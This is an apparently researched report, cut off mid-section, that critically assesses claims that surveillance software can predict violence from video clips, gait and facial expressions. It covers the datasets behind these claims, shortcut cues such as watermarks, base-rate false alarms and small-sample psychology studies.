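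Aparicio Borjas and colleagues call such angles "robust indicators of aggressive intent". Their labels only separate pushes from normal movement, so the results apply to pushes that have already begun and don't measure what anyone intended.

Larger systems usually add image features. A neural network pretrained on a large collection of photographs converts each frame, or a crop of it, into several hundred numbers. Nobody chooses what these numbers represent, so they may describe a clenched fist or the wallpaper behind it. A temporal model then combines the numbers from successive frames into one score for the clip. Using successive frames lets it distinguish a hand going up from one coming down.

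### Two collections of violent video

Researchers often train and test these models on two public datasets. *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Sultani, Chen and Shah, 2018) introduced UCF-Crime, and *Not only Look, but also Listen* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced XD-Violence.

| | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 1,900 | 4,754 |
| Total length | 128 hours | 217 hours |
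| Source | Security cameras, through YouTube and LiveLeak | 91 films, and YouTube |
| Videos containing an event | 950 | 2,405 |
| Kinds of event | 13, including fighting, assault, shoplifting, arson and road accidents | 6: abuse, car accidents, explosions, fighting, riots and shootings |
| Videos with start and end marked | Test videos only | Test videos only |

Neither dataset resembles a week of security camera footage. About half the videos contain an event, and Sultani and colleagues discarded any in which the event was unclear. Many of the events, such as car accidents, can happen without intent to harm. The film scenes in XD-Violence are choreographed, and a director may prepare the audience for a fight with music and close-ups, which security footage lacks.

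Marking the start and end of every event takes a long time, so most of the training videos have only a single label for the whole video. Sultani and colleagues found a way to learn from such labels. Their method cuts each video into 32 segments and gives each segment a score, f. Training then pushes the scores towards

highest f in a video with an event > highest f in a normal video

This approach, called multiple-instance learning, lets the model learn which part of a video is abnormal without labels for each part. But the model can satisfy the rule by giving the highest score to any segment that reveals which kind of video it came from, even if that segment doesn't contain the violence.

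The first model trained this way had an AUC of 0.75 on UCF-Crime. Later models reached 0.88, according to *Latent Clarity* (Samad, 2026). The first model flagged only 1.9% of normal footage at its standard threshold. Its false alarms included insects flying in front of a lens and a crowd gathering to watch a relay race.

### Recognising a fight and foreseeing one

These results mostly measure how well software recognises violence that is already on screen. The standard test counts the frames before an event as normal, so a model that raised its anomaly score two seconds early would be penalised. The AUC also does not measure how quickly a model responds once an event has begun. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection*, proposed a measure that rewards early detection and found that some models with good conventional scores did worse on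 it.

Liu and colleagues also had new annotators mark the test videos again. The annotators agreed fairly well about when events began, typically to within about half a second, but much less about how long they lasted. In three UCF-Crime categories (stealing, shoplifting and burglary), they judged at least 30% of the videos to be normal. A man who takes a T-shirt off a rack may work in the shop, and the footage doesn't show whether he does.

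*Pre-Fight Detection* (Blunsden and Fisher, 2009) was an early attempt to recognise the run-up to a fight. The software found small blocks of video with strong movement, matched each block to one of 40 typical patterns and counted how often each pattern occurred. A classifier then labelled the footage as normal behaviour, pre-fight, fight or post-fight.

They first tested the software on sequences that people had already cut to show only one kind of behaviour each. In the BEHAVE dataset, it recognised 88% of the pre-fight sequences. They then ran it on continuous video, where it had to label every moment without knowing where one behaviour ended and the next began. This time it recognised 20% of the pre-fight footage in BEHAVE, labelling 42% as normal and 38% as a fight. In CAVIAR, a much smaller dataset, it recognised none of the pre-fight footage.

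Overall accuracy on BEHAVE fell only from 90% to 89%, even though the software had almost stopped recognising the run-up to fights. Most of the continuous video was normal, and the software still labelled most of that correctly. Even the 20% for the run-up may be too high, because some of the scenes were acted and the software could use frames from after the moment it was labelling.

A newer model (Samad, 2026) predicts how a scene will develop over the next moments and scores that prediction. On UCF-Crime, its advantage peaked at 8.9 percentage points half a second before the marked start of an event. On XD-Violence, without retraining, its advantage was 4.5 points a second and a half before the start. These results are evidence that something can be anticipated. However, annotators typically differ by about half a second on when an event starts, so some of the footage counted as "before"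 may already show the beginning. The events also include road accidents, and a model can predict that a skidding car will hit a wall without inferring anything about the driver's intentions.

### 443 clips that stop before the violence

In September 2026, Penchala and colleagues published a more direct test. They went through the XD-Violence dataset by hand, keeping the footage before each incident and removing the incident itself. Including added normal clips, they had 443 clips of varying length. They put all clips from the same source video into the same part of the data, so that the model was never tested on a video it had trained on.

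The model uses up to 32 frames covering about four seconds, along with the sound. An image network turns the face of the largest person in each frame into features. The software converts the sound into a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment, and summarises movement with 12 measures, such as the speed of people's wrists and how abruptly their bodies accelerate. The model joins the three results into one list of numbers, calculates a probability that the clip is "risky", and raises an alert if the probability is 0.5 or above.

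The best version reached an accuracy of 91.21% and an AUC of 0.964 on 91 test clips, 29 of them normal and 62 risky. Its published sensitivity of 95.16% implies that it flagged 59 of the 62 risky clips, and its precision of 92.19% implies that it flagged 64 clips in total. The other 5 were normal clips, so the false-positive rate was 5 out of 29, or 17%. With so few normal clips, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 35%.

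The same arithmetic shows what each stream contributed. For each combination of inputs, the table gives the most accurate version.

| Input | Risky clips flagged, of 62 | Normal clips flagged, of 29 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 35 | 3 | 0.788 |
| Movement | 58 | 12 | 0.862 |
| Face | 57 | 5 | 0.952 |
| Face and sound | 58 | 6 | 0.961 |
| Face, sound and movement | 59 | 5 | 0.964 |

Penchala and colleagues conclude that combining all three works best. The evidence is thin, because the full model caught only two more risky clips than the best face-only model. With one of the three image networks they tried, the full combination did slightly worse than the face alone. They also picked the best version by its results on the test clips, which tends to overstate how well it performs.

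### What counted as risky

Penchala and colleagues write that their objective is "not to infer latent human intent" but to find out whether visible and audible cues give useful evidence of risk in the near future. A vendor who cited their results as proof that software can detect intent would be misusing them.

Under the labelling guidelines, a clip belonged in the high-risk class if it clearly showed things like "attack preparation, weapon handling, striking posture". Physically aggressive interaction also qualified. Recognising a drawn knife or a raised fist is much closer to detecting violence than to predicting it, although a warning at that point might still help because the person hasn't yet hurt anyone.

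Penchala and colleagues' guidelines for normal clips required people to look calm, with no confrontation and no visible weapon. A loud argument that ended peacefully would not count as normal. The guidelines therefore exclude the hardest cases, such as the lookalike scenes that psychologists used to test CCTV operators. The model's 17% false-positive rate comes from clips in which people seemed calm, and it could well be higher among people who are arguing.

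Calm attackers are also missing because they show none of the cues that would mark a clip as risky, so the 95% sensitivity does not cover their attacks.

The model probably picks up some of the escalation that the annotators saw. The researchers had graded the risky clips as low, medium or high, but trained the model only to distinguish risky clips from normal ones. Its average scores still generally rose with the grade.

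### The same model on an ordinary camera

In the test, about two-thirds of the clips were risky. If instead 1 clip in 10,000 preceded violence and the model's error rates stayed the same, a million clips would include 100 that preceded violence, and the model would flag about 95 of them. It would also flag about 172,000 of the 999,900 harmless clips, so roughly one alert in 1,800 would be correct.

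The small number of normal test clips makes this figure uncertain. If the false-positive rate were 8%, about one alert in 800 would be true, and at 35%, about one in 3,600. A guard who had to respond to each alert could not tolerate any of these rates.

A base rate of 1 in 10,000 is also quite high. A day of video contains 21,600 four-second clips, so this rate would mean about two violent incidents a day in front of a single camera. To catch them, the model would flag about 3,700 clips a day, or one every 23 seconds. The number might be lower in practice, since an empty corridor would presumably trigger fewer alerts than the test clips, which show people, but it would have to fall more than a hundredfold before someone could check every alert.

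The sound-only version shows that accuracy reveals little about this problem. It classified 67% of the test clips correctly, slightly fewer than a model that flagged every clip. But it flagged so few normal clips that its likelihood ratio was about 5.5, the same as the full model's. Where violence is rare, an alert from either version would be about equally trustworthy, though the sound-only version would miss many more incidents.

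### Telling the videos apart before anything happens

A month before Penchala and colleagues' paper, Ganesh's *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?* (2026) examined what models learn from these same datasets. Ganesh changed only how the people were described in the system's input.

The simplest description used seven measures taken from the boxes around people, such as the number of people, how far apart they stood and how fast they approached each other. More elaborate descriptions used measures based on body points, including the distance from one person's wrist to another's head. On 165 UCF-Crime videos, 15 of them violent, none of the pose descriptions did better than the boxes. In a simple statistical test, the boxes had an AUC of 0.72, and the pose descriptions ranged from 0.58 to 0.64. With only 15 violent videos, a small benefit from pose could easily have gone unnoticed,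 and Ganesh did not test the largest pose models.

Ganesh then tried image features, taken either from a crop around the people involved or from the whole frame, and added a larger sample of 436 videos from XD-Violence. Both kinds of feature did much better than the boxes. Whole frames did about as well as crops on UCF-Crime, and better on XD-Violence in all four repetitions of the experiment, even though the violence happens inside the crop.

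This suggested that something outside the interaction was giving the answer away, so Ganesh cut each violent video at the moment when the violence began and used only the earlier part. The videos kept their "violent" label. If a model had been relying on the violence, its AUC should have fallen to about 0.5. The share of its performance that survived is

retained = (AUC before the event − 0.5) / (AUC for the whole video − 0.5)

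Cutting the violent videos also made them shorter, so a model could learn to identify them by length. Ganesh therefore shortened the normal videos too, to lengths drawn at random from those of the cut violent ones. For whole frames on XD-Violence, this control reduced the retained share from 98% to 70%. The table gives the results with the control, and each range covers two ways of scoring the videos.

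| Input | AUC, UCF-Crime | Retained before the event | AUC, XD-Violence | Retained before the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.69 | 79–84% | 0.83 | 39–46% |
| Crops of the people | 0.89 | 70–82% | 0.92 | 50–57% |
| Whole frames | 0.91 | 83–91% | 0.96 | 70–71% |

So between 39% and 91% of the separation was available before the violence started. For whole frames on XD-Violence, the figure was 71%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.83.

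Late labels could explain this if the violence began before the marked start. Ganesh checked the ten videos with the least footage before the event and found one in which a fight was already under way. The clue in another was a title card, which announced what the video showed and filled all the footage before the marked start. In a third, the clue was a website's watermark, which appeared in every frame, including 39 seconds without violence. The normal surveillance videos had no title cards or watermarks of this kind.

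Machine-learning researchers call such clues shortcuts, meaning features that separate the classes in a dataset but have nothing to do with the event of interest. A model that learned to recognise the watermark would classify that video correctly but be useless for footage from a station platform.

Ganesh accepts that some of the early signal may come from real warnings rather than shortcuts. People may shout, square up or move towards each other before a fight, and a system that anticipates violence should use this. The test cannot separate such warnings from watermarks and camera angles. Ganesh still thinks much of the signal is not evidence of the event, partly because most of the inspected footage showed no visible warning, and partly because seven crude measures retained a large share of their performance. The second reason is weaker, since one of those measures is people moving towards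 each other, which is a plausible sign of a coming fight.

### When the place gives the answer away

A model can also learn that certain places are violent. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with ShanghaiTech, a set of campus recordings with both normal and abnormal behaviour at the same locations. They trained a model on normal videos from six locations and abnormal videos from four others. Its AUC on new locations was 0.95.

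They then swapped the locations, testing the model on abnormal videos from the six places where its training videos were normal and normal videos from the four where they were abnormal. The AUC fell to 0.16, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 44%. The model had largely learned where abnormal things happened. The first test could not reveal this because every location in it was new.

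UCF-Crime and XD-Violence don't include normal and violent videos of the same scene, so they can't be used for this kind of test. Wu and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. For XD-Violence, they collected many non-violent videos with backgrounds similar to those of the violent ones, though these still showed different places, filmed with different cameras. The similar backgrounds seem to have helped, since Ganesh found that models retained less of their performance before the event on XD-Violence than on UCF-Crime.

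### Two explanations for one result

Ganesh's findings make Penchala and colleagues' AUC of 0.964 hard to interpret. All their clips came from XD-Violence, and the risky ones came from just before the violence, where Ganesh found that models could already separate the two kinds of video quite well. The model may have detected people becoming aggressive, but it may also have relied on the darker lighting or tenser music that violent films tend to have. Keeping each source video in one part of the data stops a model from recognising a particular film, but the model can still rely on a style that many violent films share.

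Both explanations are probably partly true. Film style alone can't easily explain why scores rose across the risk grades, and the risky clips contained visible confrontations that the model could detect. But using faces alone worked nearly as well as using the full model, and a cropped face shows the film's lighting and picture quality as well as the person's expression. Together, the two papers establish that footage from before an incident contains information about which videos turn violent, but not how much of that information would be present in footage from a camera that films the same place all day.

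Researchers could help settle this by comparing the four seconds before each incident with four seconds from a few minutes earlier in the same recording. The camera, the watermark and usually the location would be the same in both clips, so a higher score for the later clip would have to come from something that changed. In security footage, which has no soundtrack, that would mostly be people's behaviour.

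### Moving to another dataset

Testing a model on videos that other people collected can also expose shortcuts. In *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance*, Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues (2026) did this with three public datasets of short clips. Their models only had to detect violence that was already visible, which should be easier than anticipating it. The ranges in the table cover three versions of the model.

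| Training data | Accuracy on new clips from the same dataset | Accuracy on the other two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SCVD | 98.8–99.4% | 62.7–70.0% |
| RWF-2000 | 78.5–82.8% | 65.7–72.0% |
| Real-Life Violence Situations | 96.3–96.7% | 58.3–63.2% |

A model that seemed almost perfect on its own dataset misclassified about a third of the clips from elsewhere. Training on two datasets raised accuracy on the third to between 67% and 79%. Part of the loss in accuracy came from the threshold. One model had an accuracy of only 63% on unfamiliar clips but an AUC of 0.84, so it still ranked them reasonably well, and a new threshold would have recovered some of the accuracy. But an operator would need examples of violence from the new site to set that threshold, and such examples are scarce almost everywhere.

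In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) tested software that learns what is normal in one place and flags whatever looks different. The average AUC was 0.70 on the dataset that supplied the normal footage and 0.50, equivalent to chance, on others. At a threshold that caught 90% of abnormal frames, the software produced about 32,000 false alarms an hour. Each false alarm is a single frame, and there were 36,000 frames an hour, so the software would be signalling an alarm most of the time. The experiment used a deliberately plain method, and the "anomalies" were things like bicycles on a footpath. The results are therefore better evidence of the danger of treating the unusual as threatening than of how well the best violence detectors perform.

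Some newer models transfer better. *Open-Vocabulary Video Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes one that stayed competitive with other methods when trained on UCF-Crime and tested on XD-Violence, or the reverse. Samad's model had an AUC of 0.90 on UCF-Crime clips and 0.82 on XD-Violence clips without retraining. A large drop therefore isn't inevitable. But the videos of violence in both datasets come from the internet, so the datasets may share some shortcuts, and success on both is weaker evidence than success on a live camera would be.

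### Running without a break

Violence is harder to predict from continuous footage than from clips, even within the same dataset. Samad's AUC fell from 0.90 on selected one-second clips to 0.63 on whole UCF-Crime videos. Samad attributes this partly to the standard test, which penalises early warnings. That is a fair point, but it can't explain the drop in Blunsden and Fisher's results. They scored their software directly on pre-fight footage, and the share it recognised fell from 88% to 20%.

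Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring a detection to persist across several frames before alerting anyone. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) presents a system that does this, on the grounds that an accurate detector becomes unusable if it reports every frame separately. Waiting works well against brief glitches, such as an insect on the lens, but less well when a man paces for ten minutes, since he looks equally suspicious in every frame. It also delays the alarm, so a system designed to give four seconds' warning would give only one if it took three seconds to confirm the detection.

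Tests on continuous video can count false alarms over time, a measure that matters to a guard. The evaluation described in *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (2023) measures how many real events a system misses when it is allowed 0.1 false alarms per minute for each activity it looks for. That limit still permits 144 false alarms a day per activity from one camera. If Penchala and colleagues' model judged a new four-second clip 15 times a minute, its 17% false-positive rate would produce about 2.6 false alarms a minute, 26 times the limit. The rate would have to fall below about 0.7% to meet the limit. Their test had 29 harmless clips, but by the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would take about 450 independent harmless clips with no false alarms.

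## Predicting aggression from the way people walk

An ordinary camera can record people's gait from a distance, even when their faces are covered or too small to make out. Some engineers therefore hope to use gait to pick out dangerous people. Aung and Kusakunniran (2024) write in *A comprehensive review of gait analysis using deep learning approaches* that stride length, pace and posture make it easier to spot "potential aggressive or violent intent".

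### Three claims about one walk

Gait analysis starts with the positions of a person's joints. In a laboratory, researchers stick reflective markers on the body and film them with many cameras, which gives each marker's position in three dimensions. Surveillance software has to estimate the joints' positions from a two-dimensional image. Either way, the positions yield measures such as walking speed, stride length and range of motion, which is the largest angle a body part reaches during a stride minus the smallest.

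People draw three different conclusions from these measures, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about the walker | What researchers would have to record |
|---|---|
| He is an aggressive person | His behaviour over months or years |
| He is angry | What he felt during that walk |
| He is about to attack someone | What he did in the next few seconds or minutes |

Suppose a man's walk shows that he has an aggressive temperament. He may pass through the same station five hundred times a year and hit somebody once. The sign of his temperament would be there every time, so a guard could not use it to predict on which day he would be violent. A sign of anger would vary from day to day, but most angry people hit no one, and someone who has planned an attack may be calm.

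The effects described in the first two claims are also hard to separate. *Differences in gait kinematics and spatiotemporal parameters*, a motion-capture study, cites research in which extraverts walked faster and took longer steps when they felt pleasure. Software can't determine from a single recording whether a man is walking briskly because of his mood or because he always does.

### Twenty-nine people on a treadmill

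The best-known evidence for the first claim comes from *Evidence of Big Five and Aggressive Personalities in Gait Biomechanics* (Satchell, Morris and colleagues, 2016). Sixteen men and 13 women, about 21 years old on average, walked on a treadmill for a minute at their natural speed while 16 cameras tracked markers on their bodies. They then filled in questionnaires about their personality and usual aggressiveness.

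When people step forward with the left foot, the left side of the pelvis moves forward and the left shoulder moves back. Satchell and colleagues measured how far the upper body turned relative to the pelvis. People whose upper bodies turned more tended to report more physical aggression.

| Group | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 13 women | 0.74 | 0.004 |
| 16 men | 0.47 | 0.066 |
| All 29 | 0.43 | 0.019 |

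A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if gait and aggression were unrelated, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The result for men is not significant by that standard. The difference between men and women is not significant either, so the study doesn't show that the link is stronger in women.

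A bigger problem is the number of correlations the researchers calculated. They had nine traits (four kinds of aggression and five broad personality traits), four gait measures and three groupings of people:

9 × 4 × 3 = 108

If gait were unrelated to personality, about 5 of the 108 correlations would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance, but 13 did. The Bonferroni correction, a common way to account for multiple tests, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a cut-off of about 0.0005 here. The smallest p-value in the study was 0.001, so none of the correlations passes. Counting only the four aggression scales leaves 48 tests and a cut-off of about 0.001, and none of those correlations passes either.

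Thirteen is still more than five, so there may be a real effect. But the tests overlap, since the group of 29 combines the two smaller groups, and a chance result among the women can easily reappear in the total. Satchell and colleagues said they had no firm hypotheses and called the work exploratory. Their conclusion is bolder, as they report "a large number of strong correlations" and suggest that CCTV observers could learn to recognise the aggressive walk and so foresee crimes better. They also acknowledge that their equipment recorded more detail than a person could process, which makes it doubtful that an observer could see the difference at all.

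The correlation for all 29 people is lower than for either sex alone, probably because the women's upper bodies turned more than the men's (7.7 degrees on average, compared with 5.6), while the men reported slightly more physical aggression. A system with one threshold for everybody would therefore flag women more often than men.

Even if the correlation of 0.43 were exactly right, it would be of little use to a guard. If rotation and aggressiveness both follow bell curves, the one of two walkers who rotated more would be the more aggressive about 65% of the time. The station in the earlier example had 10 attackers among a million passers-by. On the same assumption, and even if all 10 belonged to the most aggressive tenth of the population, software that flagged the tenth of walkers who rotated most would catch about 3 of them, along with 100,000 other people, so roughly 1 alert in 34,000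 would be for an attacker.

### Judging strangers as they approach

A year later, the same group asked whether people sense aggressiveness in someone walking towards them. *Can Judgments of Threat Reflect an Approaching Person's Trait Aggression?* (Satchell, Morris and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments. In the first, 61 students watched ten-second videos of 11 men and 11 women walking on a treadmill and rated how threatening each one seemed. The walkers had rated their own physical aggression on a questionnaire, which the researchers preferred to laboratory tests of aggression because those tests are not standardised.

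The average threat rating correlated with the walkers' self-reports at 0.45. Individual students' ratings correlated at only 0.20 on average, because averaging the ratings cancels out differences between students. In the second experiment, 58 new students stood four metres from a screen, half of them looking over their shoulders as if somebody were coming up behind. Looking over the shoulder made no difference, and the average ratings correlated with the self-reports at 0.43. Across all 119 students, individual correlations averaged 0.22 and ranged from −0.30 to 0.64, so some students found the more aggressive walkers less threatening. With a correlation of 0.22, a student comparing two walkers would pick the more aggressive one about 57% of the time.

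The second experiment used the same 22 videos, so it is a weaker replication than it appears. The two sets of average ratings correlated at 0.98, which mainly confirmed that students agree with each other about these particular people. A sample of 22 people is too small to say much about whether the result holds for other walkers. The researchers' own margin of error for the 0.45 runs from 0.09 to 0.73.

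The videos also showed faces and bodies, so the ratings can't be credited to gait. An earlier experiment, *First impressions* (Thoresen, Vuong and Atkinson, 2012), largely isolated movement by showing walkers only as dots at their joints. Observers tended to agree about the walkers' personalities, but their judgements were wrong, according to *What your walk says about you … is wrong* (Jarrett, 2012). The students in the 2017 study may have got their modest accuracy from faces or build, or aggressiveness may be easier to see than other traits.

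None of the 22 walkers was a violent offender, so Satchell and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to real aggressors. They argue, however, that the ability to tell such similar young people apart should not be underrated. They suggest testing whether the accuracy holds across a broader range of people. Such a test would have to include some people who have hurt someone to be useful to a guard.

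### An effect that changed direction

In 2025, Satchell and other colleagues published three linked experiments that made it clearer how far to trust small studies of this kind. In *Do We Look at a Threatening Person's Face?*, Satchell, Hall and Jones (2025) tracked viewers' eyes as they watched strangers walk on a treadmill, to test whether viewers looked longer at the heads of walkers they found threatening. The researchers registered their predictions, sample size and analysis for the third experiment in advance. The table gives the results for female walkers, the only group used in all three experiments.

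| Experiment | Observers | Change in share of the first second spent on the head, for each step up in threat |
|---|---|---|
| First | 27 | +4.6 points |
| Second | 30 | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Third | 48 | −3.6 points |
| All combined | 105 | +0.1 points (not significant) |

A step here is one standard deviation in an observer's ratings. The result of the first experiment fitted the researchers' theory (p < 0.001), but the result of the third was the opposite (p = 0.001). If they had stopped after the first, they would have published an effect that disappears in the combined data. They describe the project as a lesson in being cautious about one's own findings.

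The experiments measured where people look, so they didn't directly test whether aggressive people walk differently. But the first had 27 participants, about as many as the 2016 treadmill study, which had 29 and was not preregistered. The first eye-tracking experiment used only women, partly because the 2016 study had found a strong correlation in its 13 women.

### What an angry walk looks like

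Emotion should be easier to detect in a person's walk than personality, and there is better evidence that it affects how people walk. *Gait Variability and Spatiotemporal Parameters During Emotion-Induced Walking* cites research in which people walked about 20% faster than normal when angry or joyful, and about 10% slower when sad. Anger and joy both also came with larger arm and leg movements, so software that flagged fast walkers with swinging arms would pick up people who were happy or in a hurry as well as those who were angry.

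Much of this research also relied on acting. *Emotion and motion*, which tried to produce real emotions in 24 people, criticizes most earlier studies for having participants act out emotions, which made their movement unnatural. Tohoku University's *How do Asians express emotions through body movement* adds that earlier databases consisted mainly of simple performances, such as "walking angrily", by people from Western populations. As with staged attacks, a model trained on such performances learns how people think an angry walk should look.

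Studies that induce emotions in people before they walk have had mixed results. In *Emotion recognition using Kinect motion capture data of human gaits*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2016) made 59 people angry or happy, recorded them walking with a cheap depth camera, and trained software to tell these states from a neutral one. *How does emotion affect the way we walk?*, a thesis that used virtual reality and immersive video, found that only sadness changed how people walked. It analysed just 14 people, so it could have missed a modest effect of anger.

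The most persuasive result comes from *Emotional characteristic analysis of human gait while real-time movie viewing*, in which people walked while watching films. Everyone saw the same films, but their movements matched the feelings they reported better than the feelings the films were supposed to cause. Gait therefore seems to carry some information about what a person feels. But the study classed the films only as positive, negative or neutral, so it doesn't show that gait can distinguish anger from fear or grief.

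### Changing the swing of an arm

In 2026 Wakabayashi and colleagues published two experiments in *Royal Society Open Science* that some commentators took as a breakthrough for surveillance. They turned motion-capture recordings of walking into point-light videos and asked people which emotion they saw. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to split the walks into patterns of coordinated movement. One pattern, the joint swing of the arms and legs, varied with the emotion people saw. Observers associated larger arm movements with anger and smaller ones with sadness, according to Scimex's summary, *You can tell a lot about how someone is feeling*.

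In the second experiment, the researchers changed only the swing in walks that people had judged neutral. They made it 50% larger or smaller, according to the security blog flyingpenguin's *Angry Gait Detection*. Observers then saw anger, sadness or fear more often in walks altered to show that emotion.

flyingpenguin, which is alarmed by the prospect of such surveillance, calls this the "causal proof" that a case for deploying it had lacked. Biometric Update's *Researchers map emotional signatures in gait as footstep biometrics gain momentum* suggests more cautiously that the findings could improve security tools. But the causal chain has two links:

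walker's emotion → swing → observer's judgement

The second experiment changed the arm swing and measured observers' judgements, so it tested only the second link, from swing to judgement. A computer moved the dots in the video, and people saw anger that no walker had felt. If anything, the experiment shows how easily observers can misjudge a person who happens to swing their arms.

Put as probabilities, the experiment measured

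P(observer sees anger | large swing)

whereas a security system needs

P(walker is angry | large swing)

and the second depends on how many calm people also have a large swing. The first experiment comes closer to that, since observers did recognise emotions better than chance. However, flyingpenguin reports that the walkers were actors recalling emotional episodes, in which case their success shows that actors can convey anger through a walk.

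Other research confirms that judgments of emotion from gait depend on the observer. Edey (2017) found that people judge others' emotions relative to how they move themselves, so a slow walker may see anger in a pace that a fast walker finds normal. *Adaptation aftereffects influence the perception of specific emotions from walking gait* (2020) found that what observers had just watched changed the emotion they saw next. *Walking my way* (2018) found that the walker's gender changed which emotions people identified in point-light displays. Annotators who label walks as angry would pass these influences on to the software.

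### From a limp to an alert

Engineering papers often treat the inferences from gait to emotion and from emotion to violent intent as settled. *Threat Recognition from Gait Analysis* (Powell, Avidan and Latifi, 2019) proposes a system that would estimate the emotional state of everyone in an area from their gait. A neural network would then decide whether each person matches the emotional characteristics of "a perpetrator preparing to attack", and a human operator would review the matches. Training the network would require recordings of many people who were preparing to attack. The design also assumes that such people share an emotional state, but someone calmly planning an attack does not feel the same as someone drunk and furious.

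Aung and Kusakunniran go further, writing in their review that limping or shuffling may indicate an injury or impairment, and that moving too quickly, too slowly or in a certain direction could be a sign of "unethical behavior". They give no sensitivity or false-positive rate for any system when they discuss violent behaviour. They also list pain, arthritis, hip replacements, amputations, fatigue and old age among the things that change how people walk, so a camera that flagged unusual walks would mostly flag people for reasons like these.

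Gait is better evidence of drunkenness than of aggression. A man who staggers may well be drunk, and guards have good reason to watch drunk people at closing time. But neurological disorders can also cause an unsteady walk, and a guard who approaches the man can usually tell which is the cause.

Clothes, shoes and wet or sloping ground also affect gait or hide it from the camera. Powell and colleagues recognise that the things people carry can interfere with the data, and propose to handle this with gait energy images, which average a walker's outline over a stride. Averaging may help the software follow a person with a bag, but it can't recover the arm swing that is missing when someone pulls a suitcase. Fitness may matter too, since Dolan (2026), in *How you walk when you are happy or sad*, reports that very active people tend to keep a steady rhythm however happy they feel.

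Camera angle is a particular problem for measuring the body rotation that Satchell and colleagues studied in 2016. If a man's shoulders are 40 centimetres wide and turn by 6 degrees, they look about 2 millimetres narrower from straight in front, but from 45 degrees their apparent width changes by about 3 centimetres. The researchers avoided this problem by surrounding the treadmill with cameras, and their participants walked on a flat surface without luggage. Any link between rotation and aggression would be harder to find in a crowd.

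The real successes of gait analysis have come from identifying people. In their review, Aung and Kusakunniran describe a Danish bank robber and a British burglar whose distinctive walks helped to convict them, and list software that recognises individuals with accuracies mostly above 90%. Developers of that software know for certain whose walk each recording shows, but nobody has labels that reliable for intent. The 19 collections of walking data in the review's main list, one of them covering 26,000 people, are meant for telling people apart. Identification works best when a person's walk doesn't change with their mood, and the review lists emotional change among the limitations of identifying people by gait.

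Another argument in the review is that gait is harder to disguise than a face. This may be true of the traits that make a person's walk recognizable, which they would have to suppress at every step, but it is less convincing for anger. Researchers build their databases from people who walk angrily on request, so an attacker could presumably walk calmly on purpose. If the swing of the limbs makes a walk look angry, keeping one's hands in one's pockets might be enough to hide it.

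### Following the walkers

The Satchell studies ended when the participants left the laboratory, so they can't show whether the people with the most rotation ever hurt anyone. The nearest evidence comes from the CCTV experiments described earlier, in which some scenes did lead to crimes. Troscianko and colleagues mentioned distinctive gaits among the clues observers used but did not analyse what made them distinctive, as Satchell and colleagues noted in 2016. The people in the scenes were also gesturing and interacting, so viewers could judge them by much more than their walks.

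A psychiatric ward would be a practical place for a direct test, because patients pass the same corridor camera many times a day and staff already record assaults. Researchers could compare a patient's walk in the ten minutes before an assault with the same patient's walk at that hour on other days. This comparison would keep a limp or a habitual swagger from counting as a warning. They would still have to allow for changes in medication, which can affect both how patients walk and how they behave.

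## Reading faces for anger and threat

Companies such as Emotivae and MorphCast look for emotion mainly in the face, not the walk. Suppose a man at a ticket machine lowers his eyebrows and tightens his lips. Before software can warn a guard about him, it has to make three inferences:

facial movement → expression → emotion → violent act

To predict violence from the face of a man at a ticket machine, software has to classify his facial movements as a scowl, treat the scowl as a sign of anger, and treat the anger as a sign that he is about to attack someone. Each inference needs its own evidence. Software that recognised every scowl would still be useless for security if most people who scowl at ticket machines were just trying to read the screen.

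### From moving muscles to a scowl

Psychologists record facial movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and a colleague published in 1978. It assigns a number to each visible movement, called an action unit. Lowering the brows is unit 4, raising the upper eyelids is 5, tightening the lids is 7 and tightening the lips is 23. These four make up the usual scowl. The codes describe only what moved, so two coders can agree that a man lowered his brows while disagreeing about his mood.

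Human coders train for weeks and then work through video frame by frame, so researchers have tried to automate the job. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) report in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that software agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit faces seen from the front. In a 2017 contest that used everyday pictures, 38 algorithms trained on a million images had accuracies below 83% and F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, below 0.65. The accuracy looks better than the F1 score partly because most action units are absent from most pictures, so an algorithm can often be right by reporting none. Software has probably improved since then, but even a perfect record of muscle movements would not show what the person feels.

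A developer can also skip the action units and train a neural network to go straight from a picture to an emotion. The network learns from thousands of faces with labels such as "anger" or "sadness". For a new face, it calculates a score z for each emotion on its list and turns the scores into percentages:

p(anger) = e^z(anger) / (sum of e^z for every emotion on the list)

If the network's only labels are anger, neutral and sadness, and their scores are 2, 1 and 0, the percentages are 67%, 24% and 9%. They always add up to 100%, so the network has to divide that total among these labels even when the face shows concentration. At best, 67% means that two-thirds of similar faces in the training data were labeled "anger", not that two-thirds of people with this face are angry.

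Those labels often have little to do with anyone's feelings. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, report that two-thirds of the studies of face perception in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020 used pictures from four sources. Most of the pictures show posed faces. For two of the sources, the photographers told people which muscles to move without naming an emotion, so a woman whose picture is labelled "disgust" may have felt bored. Dawel and colleagues argue that pictures like these can show whether viewers agree about a face, but not whether they are right about the feeling. The same limit applies to software tested on such pictures. If the public datasets behind Emotivae's claim of over 90% accuracy contain mostly posed or rater-labelled faces, the figure measures how often the software agrees with photographers and raters.

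### How often angry people scowl

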